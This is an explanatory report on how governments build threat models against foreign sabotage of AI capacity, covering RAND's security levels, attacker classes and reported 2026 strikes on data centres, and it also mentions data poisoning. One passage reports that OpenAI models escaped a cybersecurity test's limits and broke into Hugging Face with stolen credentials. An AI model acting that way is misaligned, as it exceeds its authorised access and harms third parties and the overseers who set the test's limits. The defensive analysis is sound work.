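# How states model foreign sabotage of their AI and military AI, and how worst-case planning affects escalation

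## What a threat model is, and why AI capacity has become a target

A foreign state sabotages a country's artificial intelligence (AI) when it deliberately damages or disrupts, covertly or openly, that country's AI capacity. AI capacity is what a country needs to build and use AI: chips, data centres, power, trained models, data, know-how, people, and the military systems that depend on them. A government that wants to protect its AI capacity starts with a threat model, a structured statement of what it is protecting, from whom and against which attacks, how likely each attack is, and how much harm it would do. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind, and each country has much the same grounds to fear that the other will interfere with its laboratories.

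### How AI is made and run

A modern AI model begins as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers feed it huge quantities of text, images or other data, and after each batch the program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. The final numbers are the model's weights. Compute is the processing power used to train the model and then to run it for users. A 2024 report on protecting weights by RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year) and gave a reported cost of $78 million. To finish that much work in a few months, a developer needs many thousands of chips running in parallel, which in practice requires a very large building with its own heavy supply of electricity and cooling.

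The weights of such a model fill a few terabytes, so the owner can keep spare copies elsewhere, but owners don't keep spare data centres. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), describes data centres as hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are slow and expensive to build. They have averaged about 100,000 square feet, but the planners of one campus in the United Arab Emirates first envisaged ten square miles. Mint's *Decoded*, a summary of the same argument, notes that damage to the power distribution or the cooling can disable a site even if its servers are intact.

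AI capacity also depends on a long supply chain, so a country can lose capacity through events far outside its borders. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, many of them to American designs. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, built its three supercomputers on chips from the American firm Nvidia, and Martin expects Russia to have great trouble replacing them.

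### The parts of a threat model

The method comes from ordinary risk assessment. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. When the threat is a hostile person or state, the assessor also has to judge its capability, its intent and how closely it has singled out the target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula common in American security agencies, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence.

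A small example, with invented numbers, puts the parts together.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What must keep working? | A data centre where a defence ministry runs software that reads satellite images |
| Attacker | Who might strike? | A neighbouring state with a border dispute |
| Capability | What could it do? | It has long-range drones and a skilled hacking service |
| Intent | What would it gain? | The ministry would be blind in the first weeks of a border war |
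| Way of attack | How would the harm come about? | Damage to the site's power supply |
| Likelihood | How probable is an attempt, and how probable is success? | A 5% chance of an attempt each year; a 40% chance that it works |
| Consequence | What would it cost? | 42 days without the software |

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.40 by 42 gives an expected loss of 0.84 days of service a year. The ministry can reduce this loss by lowering any of the three numbers. For example, a standby site that takes over within two days cuts it to 0.04 days. But the average is a poor guide to the danger, because the neighbour would choose the six weeks when the ministry most needed the pictures.

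### Why a state's threat model differs from a company's

NIST wrote its manual for organisations of every kind, and it lists hostile attack alongside human error, equipment failure and natural disaster. Unlike the other three threats, attackers study the defences and respond by waiting, choosing a less protected target, committing more resources or changing their method. NIST calls this "threat shifting".

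Suppose the ministry strengthens its power supply, so that an attack there would succeed only 10% of the time. If the neighbour's plans stayed the same, the expected loss would fall by three quarters, to 0.21 days. But the neighbour notices and turns to the data cables, where an attack has a 30% chance of success. The expected loss is now 0.63 days, only a quarter less than it was originally. The three factors affect one another, which is why the Federation of American Scientists calls its formula a heuristic and warns against reading it as a literal equation.

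Companies also face adaptive attackers, especially criminals, but they seldom plan for the full effort of a major power. RAND remarked that discussions of commercial security often leave it out. Its own list of 38 ways to steal model weights ranges from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. There is also less evidence about stronger attackers. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed far more closely about what weak attackers can do than about what the strongest states can do. Many of the national-security specialists among them added that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A government filling in the table's likelihood row for such an opponent therefore has to rely mostly on judgement.

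The opponent may also have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will not end any country's vulnerability to nuclear attack, and that a nuclear state under enough pressure can always respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. Because a government can retaliate against an attack, its threat model should include its own response and what the opponent might do next. Hardly any company's threat model needs to include this, since a company that is attacked repairs the damage, claims on its insurance and calls the police.

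### Kinds of attack and kinds of deterrence

Computer security specialists sort harm to information systems into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Copying a model's weights is a loss of confidentiality, and it leaves the owner with a working model. Sabotage damages the owner's system by attacking its availability or integrity. An availability attack stops the system from working, as the power cut does in the example. An integrity attack makes the system give wrong results while it appears to work, as when the ministry's software keeps running but overlooks the tanks. The standby site does not help against an integrity attack because nobody knows there is a reason to switch to it.

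An intruder who breaks into a network to copy files could often use the same access to damage it. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access in peacetime in order to disrupt a network in a later crisis. A defender who finds an intruder may have no way of telling whether the aim was theft or later sabotage.

Strategists also separate two reasons for attacking first. A pre-emptive attack comes from the belief that the rival is about to strike. A preventive attack aims to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo, Morgan and colleagues, 2006), a RAND study of American policy after the attacks of September 2001, describes the preventive attacker as wanting "to fight sooner rather than later". Israel's air strikes on Egypt in 1967, launched to head off a coordinated assault by its neighbours, are the standard case of pre-emption and arguably the only unambiguous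 one in a century. Prevention is more common. In 1914 German leaders thought a great European war inevitable and expected Russia's industry to make it unbeatable before long, so they preferred to fight at once. Leaders act on what they believe, so this expectation influenced the decision even though the Germans had overestimated Russia's growth.

An attack on a rival's AI programme motivated by fear of that programme would nearly always be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the attacker would be worried about what the programme might produce some years later, not about an imminent attack. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence but usually rejects preventive ones. A preventive attacker also needs different information. Counting a rival's existing aircraft is already hard, and *Striking First* describes the preventive attacker's problem as largely one of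 prediction.

A state that wants to discourage attacks has two classic methods. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by putting concrete walls around a data centre's generators. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as a strike on the attacker's own data centre. Karl Mueller explains in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that both methods have a weakness when applied to AI. Denial works poorly when an attack takes little money or effort, because a state may as well try even if it will probably fail, and some attacks on AI take very little of either. Punishment depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it. That may be much harder when a model has quietly gone wrong than after a volley of missiles. Mueller adds a third approach, reassurance and reward, in which a state gives its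 rival reasons to prefer things as they are.

### From stolen weights to drone strikes

The first detailed threat models for advanced AI dealt with theft. RAND limited its 2024 report to the stealing, copying or mimicking of weights, reasoning that the weights hold the results of everything a developer has spent on data, chips and research, and that whoever has them can run the model without restriction. At least one leading model of its day had already leaked and could not be recovered. The report graded defences on a five-level scale, where the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), means protection that can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It described attacks on a model's integrity and availability as important but outside its scope.

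Mueller's chapter, published in September 2025, considered a state that attacks to halt or slow a rival's AI progress. He listed possible targets (laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, researchers and even investors) and means ranging from cyberattack and subtle sabotage to assassination and long-range missiles. In his account, the attacker fears that a rival will win the race to AGI and become far more powerful as a result. Others feared superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A proposal made the same year, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), held that rival powers should deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. But Mueller wrote that China's leaders might have no interest in stopping American progress and might prefer to follow close behind and copy it, in which case they would send spies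 and leave the data centres alone.

Physical attacks came next, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 and Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's that October. In *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian version of a Scientific American article (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox said that 2026 would be the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centres became routine. Martin points out in the same article that most of the industry's security standards deal with who can get in through the door.

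These strikes are good evidence that data centres are easy to hit and that states at war will hit them. They are much weaker evidence for the danger Mueller had in mind, because neither case shows a state attacking to keep a rival from pulling ahead in AI. Both campaigns were part of wars already under way, and Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres.

A planner could respond to all this with worst-case planning, which means preparing for the most damaging thing a rival could do, however unlikely. But steps that one state takes for its own safety can make another less safe, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. The other state may see those steps and react. In the example, suppose the neighbour takes the strengthened power supply as a sign that the ministry is preparing for war, and the yearly chance of an attempt rises from 5% to 8%.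 If an attack on the cables still has a 30% chance of success, the expected loss is about one day a year, up from 0.84 days before the ministry had spent anything. Anyone building a threat model for AI capacity therefore has to work out how a state can prepare for sabotage without making it more likely.

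## Listing what must be protected and the strength of attacker to plan for

A government modeling threats to its "AI capacity" has to divide it into assets it could lose separately, because the term is too broad to use as a single entry. Most of these assets fall into four groups: the ability to develop frontier models (the most advanced of their day), the ability to run models at scale, the military systems that rely on AI, and the industry that supplies all three. The government also has to decide how strong an attacker to plan for, because if it considers only criminals, its list will leave out much of what a major power could reach.

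### Four things a country can lose

The thresholds in this table are rough, and each government would set its own.

| What the country loses | What would count as serious | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Development of frontier models | Months of delay, or a new model that nobody can trust | A few very large training sites, saved copies of unfinished models, a small number of skilled people |
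| Running models at scale | Days without service in a crisis | Data centres at home and abroad, with their power and cooling |
| Military systems that rely on AI | Hours of outage in combat, wrong outputs, or commanders who stop believing the outputs | Commercial cloud services and privately built models |
| The industrial base | A shortage of chips or power equipment that lasts for years | Chip factories in Taiwan, transformers, parts from China |

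Development is fragile because a training run occupies a huge site for months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) identifies two parts of such a site that ordinary security standards cover badly. One is the store of checkpoints, the copies of the partly trained model that engineers save at intervals to resume from after a fault. If an attacker corrupted the checkpoints, a brief interruption could force engineers to restart training from the beginning. The other is the management network, which engineers use to control the machines. An intruder there may be able to spread across the whole cluster.

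How much delay a country can tolerate depends on how fast it expects AI to advance. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with the leading laboratories on security. In a talk, *Security* (2025), she argued that once AI systems do much of the research on their own successors, progress could become so fast that a country sabotaged then might never catch up. She said nobody knows whether the margin would be days, weeks or months. If she is right, the table's threshold for development is too lenient. But her argument rests on a disputed forecast of runaway progress, and a government that doubts it can treat the loss of a few weeks as a setback it can recover from.

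Running models for users is easier to spread over many sites, so losing one building matters less if other sites have spare capacity. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), estimate that almost three-quarters of AI compute was in the United States as of May 2025. A British or German planner therefore has to list data centres that another government protects.

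Military systems share many of these dependencies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the AI industry's turn to military work as an emerging source of harm. When armed forces use commercial data centres, one attack can interrupt both civilian and military services, and the military work gives an enemy a reason to attack that site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian state media gave this reason for the strike on Amazon's site in Bahrain. A commentary on the website Defense.info argues that sharing a site becomes a liability once the site contributes meaningfully to military activity, and that the United States has the same weakness, more concentrated, a few miles from the Pentagon.

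Commanders' trust in their software belongs on the military list too. If they learn that someone has tampered with one version, they may switch off other versions that work properly. A convincing rumour of tampering could have the same effect.

The industrial base would fail more slowly. A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of advanced chips even if nobody was thinking about AI, but existing data centres would keep working and the shortage would hurt new construction first. Power and cooling equipment gets less attention than chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that Western data centres depend on some components from China. China could withhold them, or its agents could tamper with them before installation. IAPS asks governments to map these components comprehensively, which suggests nobody yet has a full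 list. The Carnegie report adds critical minerals, some of whose supply chokepoints are outside the democratic world.

### Data centres abroad

America's allies already rely on data centres abroad, and the United States may do the same for some of its most advanced work. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. One of the agreements involves the largest AI campus outside the United States, The Cipher Brief reported. According to Brookings, the Gulf states attract these projects with cheap energy, easy permits and plentiful investment money, while American projects in some areas wait years for a grid connection and some counties have stopped new construction.

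Brookings sees four risks in building abroad:

- **Concentrated value.** A single site can hold advanced chips, training data and model weights, so one theft or act of sabotage could quickly become a strategic disadvantage.
- **Foreign law.** Even a close ally may have the legal power to make a company hand over data or change how it operates.
- **Dependency.** Data centres are expensive to relocate, which gives the host leverage in any later dispute.
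- **Physical danger.** In an unstable region the American government may have no control over the threats. Reinforced buildings and air defences cost a lot and may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drones.

Only the first and last of these describe an enemy attack. The other two matter to a threat model because the host's laws and politics will affect who may guard the site and how freely its American owner can respond after an attack.

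Brookings compares a possible reliance on foreign AI data centres to the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, though it calls the analogy imperfect and doubts that the data centres will ever become as concentrated. If training clusters were concentrated in a few foreign places, the United States might take on new commitments to defend them. An attack on a data centre in the Gulf could then draw the United States into a conflict it would otherwise have avoided.

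The paper is the first in a series partly funded by Google's philanthropic arm, and so far it names the risks without estimating their likelihood or severity. It raises the question of which kinds of work should go to which countries, and on what conditions, but does not oppose foreign sites. The think tank CNAS (2025) also favoured building secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that would keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute. But safeguards are harder to enforce abroad. The American law and national security publication Lawfare suggests that regulators set minimum security rules for buildings where sensitive AI projects share space with other tenants, but American regulators have no jurisdiction over such buildings overseas.

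Users get faster answers from a model that runs near them, which is a good reason to run models around the world. Training can happen almost anywhere, so developers can easily move it to wherever power is cheap, even though losing it would do the most harm to a country in a close race.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND ranks five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC) and defines a security level (SL) for each, which is the protection needed against that class.

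| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | A criminal gang, or an insider | SL3 |
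| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency on routine work | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, several years | Up to $1 billion | A leading state pursuing a top priority | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so the same state can appear in more than one row. RAND thinks the most capable states can each mount over 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. An OC5 team has expertise years ahead of anything public and can use network access that its government has built up over decades. Insiders are in OC3 because their access compensates for their lack of money.

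The Carnegie report projects that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. A rival that feared the results might think a billion dollars a reasonable price for an attack. RAND also warns against judging an attack by its full cost, since states can reuse the tools they build.

The higher security levels carry weaker assurances of stopping the attackers they are designed for. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

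The scale is also limited for sabotage because most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign power that wants to copy the weights unnoticed, while a saboteur may not mind being noticed. A state that could never manage an OC5 theft may still own enough drones to wreck the building, so a planner has to ask separately how skilled the attacker is and whether it would use open force.

### Theft and sabotage rank the assets differently

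RAND has since extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker. With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 ways to obtain an insight. These insights can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months.

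Insights are harder to guard than weights, which an owner can confine to a few servers. An insight exists in code, in documents and in people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. At ISL3, a laboratory screens new employees and bans personal devices from research. At ISL5, it may need on-site living quarters and separate suppliers for separate teams. The scales for weights and insights are independent enough that a laboratory could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights.

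These priorities apply to theft, and for sabotage they nearly reverse. A method that fifty researchers know is easy to steal but almost impossible to destroy, and weights survive as long as one clean copy does, whereas a data centre is easy to damage. A government that took its asset list from the literature on theft would put weights and insights at the top and might leave out electrical transformers. The two threats overlap because, as Thiergart pointed out, stolen methods can help an attacker plan sabotage more effectively.

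Some protections against theft also make a system harder to repair. Keeping few copies of the weights reduces the risk of theft, but recovering from sabotage is easier with spares in several places. RAND's highest security level puts secrecy ahead of keeping the service running, and bars engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

The newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published as a first draft in March 2026, is meant to cover both theft and sabotage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for the same OC5 attacker but aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Their main case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, where they think hostile states would have strong reasons either to acquire the capability or to stop a rival from getting it. Their list of assets includes the data that goes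 into a model, since an attacker could poison it. The draft doesn't fully settle what a building needs, because that depends on whether its owner fears only theft or also sabotage.

### Where the laboratories stand

RAND wrote in mid-2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were far behind. She stressed that the estimate was her own and that nobody had published such figures. Her work with the laboratories makes her unusually well informed but also gives her a professional interest in the problem.

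The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found that security varied across the industry. Some developers had committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public commitment. It added that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, put the frontier companies broadly at SL3 and credited Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure.

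Even SL3 may be too high a rating. According to the same essay, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. SL3 is supposed to cover this kind of weakness, because RAND expects a company at that level to hold its suppliers to its own security standard.

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. Until then, a government should assume that a major power can get into any laboratory it cares enough about. A security level doesn't show how quickly staff would notice altered data after a break-in or how long they would need to recover.

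### One training run, two attackers

Suppose a laboratory is three months into a six-month training run. It first plans for an OC3 attacker, in this case a criminal gang that locks the machines and demands a ransom. It lists the administrators' accounts, the management network, the checkpoints and the people who can reach them. If the laboratory keeps clean checkpoints out of the gang's reach, the attack might set it back a week or two.

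Now the laboratory plans for OC5. The attacker is a rival state that wants the new model to disappoint, and it has been preparing since before the building went up. The original list still applies, but it has become much longer:

- **Suppliers.** Someone may have altered the cables, cooling or power equipment before delivery.
- **Training data.** Outside data may carry hidden damage, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker.
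- **Backups.** The clean checkpoints may not be clean, because the damage may have begun before the laboratory saved them.
- **Tests.** The laboratory needs some way of telling a sabotaged model from one that simply turned out badly.

What counts as a serious loss has also changed. The gang could set the laboratory back a couple of weeks and would announce itself, while the state could waste the entire six months without anyone knowing about the attack. Many of the new entries are outside the laboratory's control. It can't inspect a foreign factory or vet staff as an intelligence agency would, and RAND expects that full SL5 protection would probably require help from the national security community.

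No country can afford to plan for OC5 everywhere, and companies have competitive reasons not to adopt such protection voluntarily. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged SL3 appropriate for the models of its day. It argued that real assurance would take SL5, but that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt that level alone, partly because less careful competitors would be putting it under time pressure. A government can impose the same requirement on every company or pay for the protection itself. It might plan for OC5 at the few sites that train frontier models or run essential military systems, OC4 at the large commercial data centres, and OC3 at the rest, and separately check what a drone could do at each site.

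## The ways of attack, and the evidence for each

Once a government knows what it has to protect and how strong an attacker to plan for, it has to decide which kinds of attack to spend money defending against. The strength of the evidence varies widely between them. Drones have wrecked data centres, but the best-known result on corrupted training data comes from an experiment on fairly small models, and some of the most alarming scenarios are supported only by argument.

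The evidence for each method of attack falls into four rough grades. In the strongest, attackers have already used the method against facilities that train or run AI. In the second, they have used it only against similar targets, such as power grids and telephone cables. In the third, researchers have made it work in an experiment, and in the fourth, people have only argued that it would work. A method with a low grade may still be dangerous, because states hide their covert operations and the record will always be fuller for attacks that nobody can hide.

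### Drones and missiles

In the early hours of 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran that weekend, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases. AWS initially told customers about a local power problem, and when it later confirmed the drone strikes, it didn't say who had launched them, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) could not say for certain whether Iran had aimed at AWS. Accounts of what caused the damage in Bahrain still differ. AWS described a drone strike close to its building, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*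 attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone.

About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf. It also threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, though no strike followed. The Gulf states have about 115 data centres. In October Iran's security chief said that these would be targets if the war resumed, and that hitting them would cause a new Great Depression in the United States. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian summary of a CNN analysis, reports that about six analysts expected serious harm to the region's economies and very little to America's.

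The damage was far worse than AWS first thought. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centres, so that customers who use several zones can survive the loss of one. In the Emirates the strikes impaired two of the three zones. In Bahrain a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. AWS said in March that recovery would take at least a day. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover anything stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three Emirati zones, as Help Net Security reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. AWS began recommending this after it lost the first Bahraini zone in March, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.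 Spare zones protect well against fires and power cuts, which seldom affect two zones in the same month, but an attacker can deliberately hit several.

Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centres that autumn. The table lists the strikes with a known date or target. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the dates of the Ukrainian strikes. The information on most of the Russian strikes comes from defence ministry statements relayed by the trade publication CNews (2026) and the business daily Kommersant (2026).

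| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iran | AWS sites in the Emirates and Bahrain | Some data lost for good |
| September | Russia | De Novo, New-Telco and United DC, Ukraine | Russia claims all three served the army or the security services |
| 23 September | Russia | MiroHost, Kyiv | Site destroyed; about one customer in 20 affected |
| Late September | Russia | Vodafone and Omega Telecom data centres, the Parkovy telecoms centre and an office of the mobile operator Kyivstar | Trouble at several internet and hosting providers |
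| Early October | Russia | Ukrsibbank data centre, Kyiv | Russia claims it processed intelligence |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; operations suspended |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Drone maker claims several modules disabled |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Company acknowledged a hit |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Company acknowledged a hit |
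| 18 October | Ukraine | Data centre serving VKontakte, St Petersburg | Failures in the company's services |
| November | Russia | MKM Telecom, Ukraine | Russian claim only |
| 2 December | Russia | Data centre in Dnipro | Extent of damage undisclosed |

The Yandex strikes are the clearest case of an attack on AI capacity. The Sasovo site housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, whereas the reported losses in the Gulf were customers' websites, stored data and payments. Yandex's assistant Alisa and several AI chatbots suffered lasting disruption, and the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026) says Sberbank's GigaChat did too. It counts twelve large data centres belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte's owner VK, and says Ukraine hit six of them in October. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days.

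Russia also had little spare capacity. Industry sources put the country's cloud services at nearly 90% full, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026), and President Putin ordered private operators to set aside a tenth of their capacity for Russian information services. Ukraine was better prepared. Before the attack, MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which is why the loss of an entire building, reported by Stokel-Walker, affected so few of its customers.

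Much of the detail comes from interested parties. The Russian defence ministry says that nearly every site it hit was working for the Ukrainian military. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) attributes the claim about Kaluga, a 63-megawatt site and Yandex's largest, to the company that makes the drones. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the Sberbank site as Russia's biggest data centre, but the Council on Foreign Relations article describes it as still under construction, so the strike may have reduced Russia's future capacity more than its present service. President Zelensky suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media. Others soon disputed this, although LB.ua cites Ukrainian analysts who saw a decline.

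The campaign looks more like an attack on the Russian economy in general than on AI in particular, because its targets included the tax service's data centres and online retailers' warehouses. KSL's article also says that the attacks appear to target Russia's AI ambitions, which may be partly true.

All of these strikes happened during open wars, so the owners had some warning. Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres for about three weeks when the first drones reached Sasovo. The warning did little to help Yandex, because the air defences near its sites failed, for reasons nobody has explained publicly.

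### Hidden access to networks and control systems

A state can also stop a data centre by disrupting the systems that power, cool or connect it. American agencies warn that state-sponsored hackers are already pre-positioning themselves on the networks of the country's critical infrastructure, according to *Data Center Security* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China. *Red Kraken*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the group's persistent access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems, which analysts took as preparation for disrupting them in a crisis.

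The choice of targets supports that reading. A water utility has few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder who stays there for long probably wants something else. The list also matters for AI, because data centres buy power, water and communications from outside. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory estimate that one AI site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, draws about 751 megawatts. An attacker who could interrupt the supply to such a site could disrupt it without getting past its guards.

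Volt Typhoon is evidence only of access, so a planner looking for evidence of damage has to consider attacks on other kinds of equipment. The Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. In October 2026, attackers compromised the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, and the temperature rose until the shops had to throw food away. WilmerHale uses the French case to warn data-centre developers, who depend on control systems for their cooling. The comparison of equipment is reasonable, but a supermarket freezer probably has much weaker protection than the cooling plant of a frontier data centre.

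Intruders can also break into AI companies' own networks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test, combined stolen credentials with previously unknown vulnerabilities, and broke into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. No state was involved, and the models were trying to complete their test. The breach still suggests that a determined intruder can get into a well-known AI company, possibly without a large human team.

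A defender who finds a pre-positioned intruder may learn of the danger years before any attack, without learning when the attack would come or whether other intruders remain. If the intruder goes unnoticed, the defender gets no warning. The attacker can also hope to stay anonymous, since cyber operations leave less evidence of who acted than drones do.

### Cut cables and the question of intent

Undersea cables matter more for running models than for training them, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the site, while customers abroad need a connection to use the model. Verineia Codrean of the consultancy Euroatlas told CNN that without a reliable connection even a fully powered data centre can become an isolated collection of hardware.

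Europe has the longest public record of suspected attacks on cables. Western officials have blamed Russia for some 200 cases of sabotage and "malign activity" in Europe since the invasion of Ukraine, according to an Associated Press count reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026). The figure gives a sense of scale, but it is not a count of proven attacks, because "malign activity" covers more than sabotage and an official's accusation is weaker evidence than a conviction.

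The cargo ship *Fitburg* left St Petersburg on 30 December 2025 with its anchor secured. According to the Helsinki District Court, someone lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters. The ship then dragged it along the seabed for about 130 kilometres, crossing nine telecommunications and power cables and a gas pipeline. It damaged two of the cables, and the court put the limited damage down to chance.

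The captain, a Russian, and the boatswain, from Azerbaijan, denied committing any crime. The prosecutors won by arguing that both men must have known that the anchor was dragging and let the ship carry on. They did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain had helped to lower it. Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage* reports that the boatswain helped keep the ship going for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. In November 2026 the judges convicted both men of aggravated sabotage and sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. Both can still appeal.

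After ten months, with eight days of hearings and a unanimous verdict, Finland has established that two sailors acted deliberately, but not that a government told them to. Finland had unusually good evidence, because it seized the ship and could follow the drag marks towards the Russian maritime boundary. Another country might have only a broken cable and a list of the ships that passed over it.

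Iran has openly threatened to cut undersea cables in the Gulf. Officials told Reuters that it has detailed plans to do so if the war resumes, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). The Israeli outlet Ynet (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that at least four ships with links to Iran lingered over cables in the Gulf of Oman in October. One tanker circled a cable for just over four hours, and a fishing boat spent five days above two others. The Israeli firm that tracked the ships thought the pattern was consistent with surveying the routes, or even laying mines. Sidharth Kaushal of the British think tank RUSI said it might be coincidence, but that Iran might also be trying to show what it could do.

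The effects of cutting cables would depend heavily on geography. Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar could suffer badly because they rely entirely on cables through the Strait of Hormuz for their internet connections. Most large networks have many other routes, and an infrastructure specialist at the research firm TeleGeography told CNN that the global internet has no single point of failure. A cable cut in the Baltic or the Gulf is therefore poor evidence that a state could disconnect the United States or Britain from its data centres.

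### Tampering with supplies

Equipment might also arrive at a data centre already compromised. WilmerHale advises developers to find out where their power, cooling, control and network equipment was designed, built, programmed and serviced, and who ultimately owns each vendor. An opponent with influence over any firm involved would have an opportunity to interfere.

The public evidence is better for software than for hardware. Microsoft reported in 2025 that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese group, had tried to break into firms that supply IT services, along with remote management tools and cloud applications, and had used stolen credentials to reach those firms' customers. The group's purpose in attacking many organisations through their suppliers was espionage, but a saboteur could use the same access.

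The case that a rival could plant doctored chips or transformers in AI data centres rests so far on those centres' dependence on outside suppliers. The Maryland and Sandia researchers list the supply of AI chips as something a rival could exploit, reasoning that a country without its own chip industry relies on foreign suppliers who can cut it off. This is a good argument that embargoes are a threat, but it is much weaker support for hidden tampering, which needs a supplier who keeps delivering and an attacker who knows where the goods are going. The researchers also left the supply chain out of their present model, which is qualitative and contains no numerical simulation.

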